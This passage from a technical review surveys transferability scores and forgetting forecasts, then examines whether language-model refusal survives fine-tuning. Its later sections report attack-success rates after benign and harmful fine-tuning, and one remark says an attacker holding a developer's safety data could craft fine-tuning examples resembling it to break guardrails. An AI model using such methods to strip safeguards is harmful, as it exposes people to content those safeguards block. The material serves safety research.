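The joint probability of "harmful" and "refusal" is (0.9 + 0.8)/4 = 0.425, and that of "harmless" and "refusal" is (0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.075. These sum to 0.5, so the probability that a prompt is harmful given a refusal is 0.425/0.5 = 0.85. By symmetry, the probability that it is harmful given an answer is 0.15. For prompt 1, the predicted probability of "harmful" is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. Doing the same for each other prompt's correct label and averaging the four log probabilities gives −0.295.

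If the model refused every prompt with the same probability, its outputs would not help distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and the score would be log 0.5, or −0.693. The score of −0.295 shows that its tendency to refuse separates them fairly well. But with only four prompts, using the same labels for both the estimates and the test inflates the score. Nguyen and colleagues warn that LEEP becomes unreliable when there are too few examples per class.

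LEEP is a lower bound on how well a model can fit the training labels after head retraining, which freezes the model and trains only a new last layer. The bound holds because LEEP's crude predictor is one of the classifiers that could sit on top of the frozen model, so the best such classifier must fit the labels at least as well. The bound does not apply to accuracy on unseen data, or to fine-tuning that changes the whole network.

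### H-score: how far apart the classes lie

H-score needs no old labels. It uses the model's features, which are usually the activations of the last layer before the output. If f(x) is the list of features for an input x, and Y is the correct label, then

H(f) = tr( cov(f(X))⁻¹ cov(E[f(X) | Y]) )

H-score starts with the average features of each class. The covariance of these averages shows how far apart the classes lie. H-score multiplies it by the inverse of the covariance of all the features, then adds up the diagonal of the result (the trace, tr).

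With a single feature, the H-score is the variance of the class averages divided by the total variance. If the feature is the probability of refusal in the four-prompt example, the class averages are 0.85 and 0.15, with a variance of 0.1225. The variance of all four values is 0.125, so the H-score is 0.98 out of a possible 1. With more features, the inverse matrix adjusts for overlap between them, so two nearly identical features add little more to the score than either would alone. The maximum score is one less than the number of classes, if there are at least that many features.

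Bao and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, introduced H-score as a measure of transferability and reported that it agreed with measured transfer on real images. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) traces H-score's mathematics to work on maximal correlation that began in the 1930s. The theory is sound but assumes a least-squares objective, which developers rarely use to train classifiers, as *PACTran* (2022) points out.

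Small datasets cause a more practical problem. A model with 512 features has a covariance matrix with more than 131,000 distinct entries, and a few hundred examples can't pin them down. In one case in *Newer is not always better* (2021), the computed H-score was about 75 times its true value. The paper's remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) gives the corrected score as

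H_α = tr( Σ_α⁻¹ (1 − α) Σ_z )

where Σ_α is the adjusted covariance of the features, Σ_z is the covariance of the class averages, and α sets the amount of shrinkage. In many of the tests in *Newer is not always better*, this change alone moved H-score ahead of more recent rivals.

### LogME: evidence for a linear model

LogME, the logarithm of maximum evidence, also uses fixed features. You and colleagues start from the common practice of adding one linear layer to a pretrained model. The simplest approach would be to find the weights w that best predict the labels from the features and to score the fit. But with many features, some set of weights will fit almost any labels by luck. LogME instead averages the fit over all possible weights, which gives a quantity called the evidence:

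p(y | F) = ∫ p(w) p(y | F, w) dw

F is the table of features, with n rows and D columns, and y is the list of labels. A lucky fit that only a tiny range of weights achieves adds little to this average.

To make the integral solvable, the method assumes that each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/α, and that the labels equal Fw plus normal noise with variance 1/β. The log evidence is then

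L(α, β) = (n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2) mᵀm − ½ log |A|

with A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy, the average weights once the labels are known. The term with ‖Fm − y‖² penalises prediction errors, and the one with mᵀm penalises large weights. The term with |A| lowers the score when only a narrow range of weights fits the data.

The algorithm finds the α and β that maximize L. It computes m, uses m to update α and β, and repeats, usually for at most three rounds. LogME is the maximum L divided by n. For a task with several classes, the algorithm represents each class as a column of ones and zeros, scores each column as a separate regression, and averages the scores.

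A LogME value means little by itself. If the features contain no information about K equally common classes, the best weights are zero, the best β is K, and the formula reduces to ½ log K − 1.42. That is −1.07 for two classes and 0.88 for a hundred. So a LogME of 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, may be barely better than the score of uninformative features. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) uses the same example to argue that such a score is informative only when compared with other models' scores on the same task.

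### How well the scores did in their own papers

Nguyen and colleagues tested LEEP on two image classifiers, pretrained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They created 200 tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100, and tried both head retraining and full fine-tuning on each. The correlation between LEEP and test accuracy was at least 0.94 in every case. On small datasets, with five classes and 50 images per class, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. On small sets of clothing images, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.63.

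In the same tests, H-score had no significant correlation with performance in 11 of 23 settings. All 11 used the ImageNet model, which has 512 features, and datasets of at most 360 images. With the CIFAR-10 model, which has only 64 features, H-score beat LEEP in seven of the eight settings with small datasets. This pattern fits the covariance problem, so the failures probably come from the estimation method more than from the idea behind H-score.

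Most of these comparisons kept the model fixed and varied the task, which is the reverse of choosing a model. Nguyen and colleagues ran one test of model choice, with nine ImageNet models and the full CIFAR-100 dataset. LEEP was a good predictor of accuracy after head retraining, but neither it nor any other score they tried was a good predictor of accuracy after full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning depends on the size and architecture of the network, which the scores don't include.

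LogME's main test was closer to the problem a developer faces. Kaichao You and colleagues fully fine-tuned ten ImageNet models on nine datasets, trying 49 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each pairing of model and dataset. The weighted τ between LogME and accuracy was about 0.5 on the worst dataset and 0.7 or 0.8 on most. LEEP's τ was negative on a dataset of textures, probably because textures have little to do with ImageNet's classes.

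LogME also works for models pretrained without labels, such as language models trained on plain text. Kaichao You and colleagues took eight of these, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and compared their LogME scores with the fine-tuned accuracies that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had published for seven language tasks. On three of the tasks, LogME ranked the models in the same order as their fine-tuned accuracies. Eight models is a small sample, though, and some lacked results for some tasks.

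Scoring one image model with LogME took 50 seconds, about 3,200 times faster than the 161,000 seconds spent fine-tuning it, which included the search for good settings. If that search covered all 49 combinations, a single run took about 55 minutes, and LogME was about 66 times faster than that. For a language model, scoring took 1,157 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the features, compared with 100,200 seconds for fine-tuning.

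### Turning a score into an accuracy forecast

A developer can't get an expected accuracy from a ranking, but Wong, McPherson and Michaels (2022), in *Assessing the Value of Transfer Learning Metrics for RF Domain Adaptation*, developed a way to forecast it from a score. Their networks classified radio signals into 23 types. They simulated 82 sets of conditions, in series that varied noise, frequency error or both, and trained a network on each set. They then transferred each network to the other conditions in its series. This gave 4,360 transferred models with known accuracies, half made by retraining the head and half by full fine-tuning.

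LEEP and LogME both correlated strongly with those accuracies, more so for head retraining than for full fine-tuning. To forecast accuracy in new conditions, the researchers fitted a straight line to the earlier results:

accuracy = β₀ × score + β₁

They also measured the average gap between the line and the true accuracies, and multiplied it by a z-score, the number of standard deviations for the desired confidence level (1.96 for 95% confidence). Suppose the line predicts 80% accuracy for a new dataset and the average gap is three percentage points. The 95% margin is then 5.9 points, so the forecast is 74% to 86%.

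This margin is too narrow if the errors follow a normal distribution. The average absolute error is then about 0.8 standard deviations, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true accuracy about 88% of the time. Using the standard deviation instead would correct this. More fundamentally, the line holds only for situations like those that produced it. Wong and colleagues used a single architecture and simulated signals, and they had to train thousands of models before they could make a forecast.

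The researchers suggest combining LEEP and LogME to make the forecasts more robust. But the two scores erred in the same direction for 62% to 88% of the models, depending on the conditions and the training method, so averaging them would cancel less error than averaging two independent forecasts.

### The best score depends on the test

By 2022, published comparisons contradicted one another, with LogME beating LEEP in one paper and losing to it in another. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, looked for the reason by running about 715,000 experiments. Each combined a pool of candidate models, a target dataset and a measure of how well the scores predicted accuracy, such as Kendall's τ. The team tested LEEP, H-score, LogME and two newer scores: NLEEP, which replaces LEEP's old labels with clusters found in the features, and GBC,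 which measures how much the classes overlap.

About 297,000 of the experiments tested whether the scores could be used to pick the best pretraining dataset for semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image. The other 418,000 tested whether they could be used to pick the best architecture for image classification. The researchers made the pools for all these experiments by recombining only about 440 fine-tuned models, so the results are far from independent.

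To measure stability, they changed one component of an experiment and computed Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings of the five scores. A value of 1 would mean the rankings were identical. For segmentation, the average was 0.23 when the target dataset changed, 0.53 when the measure of success changed and 0.60 when the pool changed. For classification, the averages were higher, at 0.62, 0.69 and 0.80 respectively. A researcher who tests on one or two datasets could therefore easily pick the wrong score as the best.

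Agostinelli and colleagues also examined the common practice of fixing the model and drawing many tasks from one large dataset. They added a trivial baseline that counts the classes in each task. The table gives the share of experiments in which each score came first, then the average weighted τ for the fixed-model tests.

| Score | First place, segmentation | First place, classification | τ, number of classes varies | τ, number of classes fixed |
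|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% | −0.78 | 0.46 |
| H-score | 18% | 3% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GBC | 13% | 6% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| NLEEP | 4% | 73% | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Number of classes | – | – | 0.87 | – |

LogME was the best score for segmentation and NLEEP the worst, but for classification NLEEP was the best and LogME a distant second. Counting the classes predicted accuracy almost as well as LEEP when the number of classes varied, and LEEP's τ fell by half when that number was fixed.

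The formulas explain much of this. For a model with no useful information about K equally common classes, LEEP is −log K, which falls from −0.69 for two classes to −4.61 for a hundred, while LogME rises from −1.07 to 0.88. Accuracy usually falls as classes are added, so when tasks differ in their number of classes, LEEP appears to predict accuracy very well and LogME appears to rank the tasks in the wrong order, regardless of how well either score assesses the model. LEEP's original correlations of 0.94 and above came from tasks with between 2 and 100 classes, so the number of classes probably accounts for a large part of them.

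Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* and found little consensus on which score is most reliable. They recommend choosing one whose assumptions suit the application.

### Choosing language models

In search, a model can become better at labelling documents while becoming worse at ranking relevant ones above irrelevant ones. *Leveraging Estimated Transferability Over Human Intuition for Model Selection in Text Ranking* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one relevant document and two irrelevant ones. Model A assigns them relevance probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.45, while model B assigns them 0.6, 0.65 and 0.1. Model B has the higher average log probability for the correct labels (−0.56 compared with −0.63), but only model A ranks the relevant document first.

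Bai and colleagues fine-tuned 25 small language models and 25 larger ones (1 to 8 billion parameters) on five datasets, which took nearly three months on one GPU. Kendall's τ between each score and the fine-tuned results ranged from 0.13 to 0.72 for LogME and from 0.22 to 0.70 for H-score, depending on the dataset and the group of models. At a τ of 0.13, LogME would order a random pair of models correctly only 56% of the time.

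The researchers' own score, AiRTran, is based on how highly a model ranks the relevant documents before fine-tuning. It first rescales the model's features to remove distortions and imitate some of the effect of training. It had the highest τ in eight of the ten comparisons, with values from 0.35 to 0.79. These figures are somewhat optimistic for every method, because each is the best result over several sizes of document set, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which size would work best. AiRTran also did better than five specialists and ChatGPT on the two datasets where the researchers asked them to rank the models.

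Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, argue that scores such as LogME miss something more basic, because they describe a model before fine-tuning and ignore how it changes during training. LENSLLM fine-tunes each candidate on a sample of the data, halves the sample repeatedly, and fits a curve to the resulting test losses:

L(D) = B / (F(Θ, t) + D^β) + E

D is the number of training examples, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β set the height and steepness of the curve. F(Θ, t) estimates how much error would remain after t training steps, based on how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Extending the curve to the full dataset gives a forecast for each model.

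Zeng and colleagues tested LENSLLM on three datasets and 14 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The correlation between forecast and actual performance was between 0.78 and 0.86. The best earlier method on each dataset, usually a simpler curve called the rectified scaling law, reached between 0.76 and 0.84, so the improvement was small. LENSLLM used between 77% and 89% less computation than fully fine-tuning every model, but it still requires some training. Zeng and colleagues did not compare it with LogME, so the results don't show how much the extra training improves the forecasts. The models, which included GPT-2, were also old by 2025.

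The same experiments suggest that a forecast can correlate poorly with the final results and still pick a good model. On Gigaword, a set of news articles and headlines, ranking the models by their performance before fine-tuning gave a correlation of −0.53 with the final results. But the model it ranked first scored 83% on a scale where 0% is the worst candidate and 100% the best, compared with 91% for LENSLLM's choice.

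A good ranking can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose five models would reach accuracies of 90%, 70%, 69%, 68% and 67%. A score that swaps the top two and gets every other pair right has a τ of 0.8, but a developer who picks its top-ranked model loses 20 points of accuracy. If a score instead puts the best model first and the other four in reverse order, its τ is −0.2, but the developer still picks the best model.

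In *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (October 2026), Kwon, Jeon and colleagues compared six methods for choosing among 43 models that process both images and text, on 22 tasks. Their preferred measure is simple regret, the accuracy of the best model minus that of the chosen one. They took pairs of methods and checked how often the one with the better ranking chose the worse model. When they judged rankings by how many of the true top five models a method had found, this happened in 25.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of accuracy of 3.3 percentage points. When they used Kendall's τ among the top five, it happened in 43.1% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

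These methods chose models from text descriptions of the tasks, and nobody fine-tuned the models afterwards. LEEP and LogME were not among them, so the exact rates may not apply to transferability scores. Kwon and colleagues also found that two of the earlier methods had used information about the target task that should have been withheld. Correcting this lowered those methods' ranking results by 14% on average. On simple regret, all four earlier methods did worse than picking the model with the highest average accuracy on the other tasks, which requires no score. That rule's average regret was 5.8 points, compared with at least 7.1 for the earlier methods.

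## Applying transferability scores to refusal

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether LEEP, H-score or LogME predicts how much refusal survives fine-tuning. Researchers have judged these scores by how well they predict accuracy on the new task, such as classifying aircraft, and a model can be perfectly accurate on that task even if it has forgotten everything else.

A score designed for one purpose can sometimes serve another, so transferability scores might work for refusal even though they haven't been tested on it. Their formulas give more reason to doubt this than the lack of a test does.

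### Why the scores say nothing about refusal

The four prompts that illustrated LEEP earlier can also show its main weakness. This example is invented. As before, the model is much more likely to refuse the two harmful prompts than the two harmless ones. Each prompt's label is now the response that fine-tuning will teach, "decline" or "answer". The same prompts appear in three datasets with different labels.

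| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | LEEP | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | decline | answer | −0.295 | 0.98 |
| Labels swapped | answer | decline | −0.295 | 0.98 |
| Every prompt answered | answer | answer | 0 | 0 |

The second dataset would train the model to help with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, yet it gets the same scores as the first. In the LEEP calculation, a refusal now predicts "answer" with the 0.85 probability that "decline" had before, and the probability of each correct label is unchanged. H-score stays the same because the two groups have only exchanged names. LogME stays the same because it averages over the labels.

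In the third dataset, "answer" is the only label, so LEEP's predictor gives it probability 1 and LEEP reaches its maximum of 0. H-score falls to its minimum, also 0, because there are no other classes to separate it from. These opposite ratings result from the dataset having a single label and have nothing to do with refusal.

Benign datasets usually look like the third one, with a helpful answer to every prompt. Under this labelling, Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K would all score 0 on both measures. But in the fine-tuning runs described earlier, benign data changed attack success by between −18.5 and +69.2 percentage points. Because the scores would be identical, they couldn't predict any of that variation.

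More detailed labels would avoid this problem. A developer could treat every possible next token as a label, and LEEP would then estimate how well the model could learn to reproduce the example answers. But the calculation still wouldn't include the harmful requests that testers will later use. Two models with identical outputs on the new data would get the same LEEP score even if one refused every harmful request and the other refused none.

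Another option is to score how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in a separate dataset. This score would not depend on the fine-tuning data, so it would give the same forecast for every fine-tuning dataset. It might not differ much between models either. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, a version trained to give fixed refusals, and a version trained to explain why a request is harmful. In all three, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts with about 99.7% accuracy. Yet Llama Guard classified 92.5% of the base model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 44.6% and 35.6% for the other two.

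The harmful and harmless prompts in that test came from different datasets, so the classifiers may have relied partly on style. Even so, H-score and LogME measure much the same kind of separation, so they would probably have rated the three models almost equally.

The scores also don't account for how fine-tuning changes a model's activations. *Evidence > Intuition* (2022) tested LogME as a way to choose language models, found it noticeably less accurate after full fine-tuning, and attributed the drop to this change. The change is a source of error when choosing a model, but a forecast of whether a model will lose refusal has to predict the change itself.

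### Forecasting which examples a model will forget

Research on catastrophic forgetting studies how later training makes a model lose abilities it already had. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) tried to predict which individual examples a model would forget. They used three models with between 400 million and 3 billion parameters: BART0 and two sizes of FLAN-T5. They found questions that a model answered wrongly, fine-tuned it on one of them for a few dozen steps, and retested it on examples from 36 tasks in its earlier training. The model now failed on between 1% and 10% of the examples it had previously answered correctly.

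A correction can damage answers that have no obvious connection to it. After one correction changed FLAN-T5's answer to a question about evaluation research from "Media Release" to "Behavior study", the model no longer recognised two questions about losing weight quickly as duplicates.

The answer to the weight-loss question changed because the correction also affected that question's logits, the scores a network gives to each possible token before converting them into probabilities. On the research question, the correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, which did no harm because neither word was a likely answer. A small part of the change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the same logits fell by 0.26 and 0.40. "Duplicates" had been only 0.07 ahead of "not", so this was enough to put "not" ahead.

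Jin and Ren's first forecaster tries to predict this carry-over:

change in logits on old example j ≈ K(j, i) × change in logits on new example i

K(j, i) measures how strongly the two examples interact. Calculating it exactly requires gradients for every output, which takes too much compute when the whole model is being trained, so a small trained network estimates it instead.

The second forecaster skips the logits and predicts the outcome directly:

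P(j is forgotten after learning i) = σ(hⱼ · hᵢ + bⱼ)

Here hⱼ and hᵢ are learned numerical summaries of the two examples, and σ converts the total into a probability. The term bⱼ reflects how often the model forgot example j after other corrections. As a baseline, the researchers used that frequency alone and flagged every example above a threshold.

They judged the forecasts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that the model forgets) and recall (the share of forgotten examples that the forecaster flags). A perfect score is 100.

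| Model and training | Frequency alone | Logit carry-over | Learned summaries with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, full fine-tuning | 55.8 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, full fine-tuning | 48.4 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

The carry-over forecaster beat the baseline only on BART0. The forecaster that used learned summaries always beat the baseline, but by only 1.6 points on the largest model. When the corrections came from unfamiliar tasks, it scored 50.1 and the baseline scored 46.2. Its score fell to 34.9 without its frequency term, so much of its performance on new tasks came from that term, which captures how easily the model forgets each example regardless of what it learns.

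These forecasts were still accurate enough to help choose which examples to rehearse. When BART0 learned a series of corrections, its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 9.3%. Rehearsing random old examples during training reduced the drop to 5.8%, and rehearsing the examples the second forecaster flagged reduced it to 1.6%.

A successor by the same researchers moves from single corrections to whole fine-tuning tasks. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned open OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and measured how much worse each resulting model became at predicting about 140,000 documents of the kind it was pretrained on. They arranged the losses in a table with a row for each task i and a column for each document j, then approximated every entry as

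zᵢⱼ ≈ αᵢ₁βⱼ₁ + αᵢ₂βⱼ₂ + … + αᵢᵣβⱼᵣ

With only the first term, each task has one strength and each document has one degree of fragility, so if one task damages a document twice as much as another task does, it damages every document twice as much. The first term alone explained more than half of the variation in forgetting, and three terms explained at least 69%.

To forecast the effect of a new task, the method measures forgetting on 30 old examples, uses the results to estimate the task's strengths, and predicts forgetting on the remaining examples. On the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B, it predicted which examples the model would get wrong with an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. However, a simpler model that adds one number for the task and one for the example scored 55.8. On unfamiliar kinds of task, every method scored between 42.9 and 44.1.

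The 30 measurements also have to come from a model that has already gone through at least part of the fine-tuning. Jin and Ren tried taking them after the first 10% of the steps, which makes the method closer to a trial run than to a forecast from the data. The method may also work less well on newer models, since three terms explained more than 88% of the variation in Pythia and another older family but only about 65% in OLMo2.

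Neither study tested refusal, though the second method would be fairly easy to adapt. The table's columns would be harmful requests instead of documents, and its rows would be the developer's earlier fine-tuning datasets. A developer that had already fine-tuned the same model dozens of times could build this table from its existing test results, but one fine-tuning a model for the first time would have no rows.

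### Guaranteeing that a fact survives

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, looked for an upper limit on the chance that a fine-tuning run makes a model forget a particular fact. They tracked each fact's margin, which is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer. The model has forgotten the fact if the margin falls below zero.

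Their method starts with one reference run on the new data. It then replays parts of that run with small changes to the weights, to see how each margin responds. The upper limit is

U = exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) )

where a is the smallest distance during the reference run between the margin and a boundary just above zero. V is the variance that the random order of the training examples adds to the margin, and c is the most that a single update can move it. R allows for changes during the run in how the margin responds to the weights. If R is as large as a, the method gives no guarantee.

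Suppose, with invented values, that a = 1, V = 0.05 and c = 0.03. With R = 0.2, the limit is 0.4%, well under Su and Zhang's 5% threshold for certifying a fact as safe. With R = 0.6, the limit is 23%, so they would not certify the fact.

The limit held in all 112 conditions tested, on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A simpler version without R certified most facts but failed in 14 conditions.

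Five predictions of forgetting that the researchers had registered in advance all failed, although the same measurements predicted the effects of small weight changes almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.974 at the main learning rate. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had tested the measurements on. A predictor of refusal that relies on gradients or small test changes at the starting weights could fail in the same way.

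The method also can't provide a low-compute forecast. The reference run alone takes as much compute as the run it is meant to assess, and the compute needed for the replays grows with the square of the number of steps. The method requires plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, which is more common for language models, the responses stopped being proportional to the weight changes after about ten steps.

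### When the safety data resemble the fine-tuning data

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to compare the new data with the data used to train the old behaviour. Findings differ on what this comparison predicts. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) examines models that predict how road users will move. The more two datasets differed, the worse the models transferred and the more they generally forgot of the first dataset. Jin and Ren found almost no relationship between similarity and forgetting in language models. They tried four measures of similarity, based on texts, gradients and weight changes, and every correlation with forgetting was between −0.1 and 0.1.

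Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that refusal was more fragile when the safety data resembled the fine-tuning data, which is the opposite of the road study's conclusion. They suggest that a model trained on a narrow range of safety examples overfits to them, and that fine-tuning on similar material then disrupts what it learned.

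To control the safety training, they began with the base version of Llama-2-7B and trained it on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples. The safety examples came from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts, with answers written by Meta's own safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each safety example z′, the researchers computed its average similarity to the n examples in the fine-tuning dataset:

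s(z′) = (1/n) Σ cos(f(z), f(z′)), summing over the fine-tuning examples z

f(z) is the list of last-layer activations at the final token of z, taken from a model without safety training. The cosine is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers then gave some models the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples with the highest averages, and others the same number with the lowest.

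They fine-tuned these models on four datasets. Two of them, Alpaca and the Samsum dialogue summaries, were benign. "Pure Bad" contained 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. "List" contained 100 Alpaca questions with answers in list form. Nothing in "List" is harmful, but the researchers chose these examples because fine-tuning on them damages refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to unsafe output from Llama-2-7B.

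| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 least similar | 1,000 most similar | 1,000 least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of four models) | 7.0 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| List | 74.3 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| Pure Bad | 67.0 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Samsum | 39.0 | 35.7 | 55.0 | 47.7 |

The models with the more similar safety data did worse in seven of these eight comparisons, and in all 24 comparisons when Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models. The direction of the effect is very consistent.

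The effect is smaller than the paper's headline figure of 10.33 percentage points, which comes from Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples. After fine-tuning on Samsum, 80.3% of that model's outputs were unsafe with the most similar safety data and 70.0% with the least similar. But models with similar safety data already produced more unsafe outputs before fine-tuning, an average of 16.7% compared with 10.3%. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves a difference of about four points.

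The next table applies the same correction to all the results. It shows how many points less safe the models with similar safety data were, averaged over the four datasets and both amounts of safety data.

| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 4.6 |

On average, the gap was 4.5 points before fine-tuning and 6.0 after, so most of the later gap reflects how well the safety examples taught refusal, with only about 1.5 points due to how well that refusal survived. Hsiung and colleagues give no range across repeated runs, and other researchers' identical runs have differed by up to nine points. The experiment may also understate the effect, because two sets of 5,000 examples drawn from a pool of 7,774 must share at least 2,226.

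Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the safety data of several models and use the model whose safety data is least similar. Most customers could not make this comparison themselves, since developers rarely publish their safety data. The researchers would prefer to keep that data private, because an attacker who had it could choose fine-tuning examples that resemble it.

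### How much safety data the model received

The same experiments suggest that the amount of safety data matters more than its similarity. With 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, 48.7% of Llama-2-7B's outputs were unsafe after fine-tuning on Samsum. The rate was 36.7% with 5,000 examples and 29.7% with the full set. Part of this difference existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 21.7%, 6.7% and 3.3%.

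Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *LoX*, because their models were equally safe at the start. They safety-trained four copies of Llama-2-7B with DPO, using between 22,500 and 65,600 examples for each. All four then had an attack success rate of 0% or 1% on 100 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems, the rate was 33% for the model with the least safety data and 15% for the model with the most, according to the paper's main text.

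The paper is inconsistent about the first of these figures. Its detailed results for the same experiment give 53%, and a separate set of results gives 47%, alongside 11% for the model with the most safety data. In every version, the model with more safety data kept more of its refusal.

That pattern did not always hold. After fine-tuning on ten examples designed to make it absolutely obedient, Llama had an attack success rate of 69% with the smaller amount of safety data and 84% with the larger. For Mistral-7B, more safety data raised the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K (from 12% to 22%) but lowered it after Alpaca (from 80% to 69%). So even when a developer knows the number of safety examples, it is a weak guide to whether safety training will survive fine-tuning.

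Perin and colleagues also looked for a trace of safety training in the weights. Let ΔW_align be the change that safety training made to a weight matrix, and ΔW_ft the further change that fine-tuning made. They used singular value decomposition to find the k directions in which ΔW_align is strongest, which they call the safety subspace. If P_k keeps only the part of a matrix that lies in those directions, their two measures are

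R_align = ‖P_k ΔW_align‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖P_k (ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

R_align is the share of the safety-training change that lies in the subspace, and R_ft is the share of the total change that lies there after fine-tuning. A ratio R_ft / R_align well below 1 means fine-tuning has diluted the safety directions. The table gives the results for k = 10.

| Safety examples | Attack success after GSM8K (%) | R_align | R_ft | R_ft / R_align |
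|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 53 | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 |
| 32,800 | 32 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 |
| 45,000 | 36 | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 |
| 65,600 | 15 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 |

Models with a higher ratio generally lost less refusal. But the ratio can't forecast this loss, because R_ft includes ΔW_ft, which doesn't exist until fine-tuning has finished. R_align is available before fine-tuning and ranks the four models almost correctly, with lower values going with smaller losses. However, four models that differ only in how much safety data they received are far too few to establish a general rule.

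There is better evidence that the subspace affects retention. A method called LoX strengthens these directions before fine-tuning by adding α P_k ΔW_align to the weights, with no further training. In the model trained on the most safety data, using only six directions and α = 1.25 reduced attack success from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on Dolly, and from 32% to 9% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. So the directions that safety training changes most seem to help refusal survive fine-tuning, but nobody has used this to predict whether it will.

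### Fixed refusals and explanations

The wording of refusals in the safety data also affects how long they last. Safety-trained models often refuse in nearly the same words. Zhang and colleagues found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that a fixed refusal is an outlier among the model's responses, because the base model would rarely produce it and it hardly depends on the request. Such a response can be trained in quickly and removed just as easily by later training.

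They supported this by comparing the gradients that different target answers produce. A larger gradient means that training changes the weights more. For the same harmful prompts, the gradient size was 58.6 for a fixed refusal and 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence, but only 7.3 for answers written for each prompt. Learning to refuse with a stock phrase therefore looked much like learning to repeat an arbitrary sentence.

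The main experiment compared three kinds of safety answer. The first was a refusal drawn from a set of stock phrases. The second was an existing instruction-tuned model's answer to the harmful request. For the third, which the researchers call NEST, an instruction-tuned model had to analyse why the request was harmful and respond accordingly. Each base model was trained on 1,000 harmful prompts with one kind of answer, plus 9,000 ordinary instructions, and then fine-tuned on 10,000 benign examples from Alpaca. The last column shows the share of safe answers that remained.

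| Model | Safety answers | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock phrases | 49.3 | 74.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Existing model's answers | 46.5 | 63.8 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NEST | 28.8 | 58.7 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock phrases | 23.9 | 86.5 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | Existing model's answers | 18.3 | 73.2 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | NEST | 10.5 | 70.1 | 33 |
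| Llama-3-8B | Stock phrases | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | Existing model's answers | 37.7 | 68.7 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | NEST | 35.1 | 60.6 | 61 |

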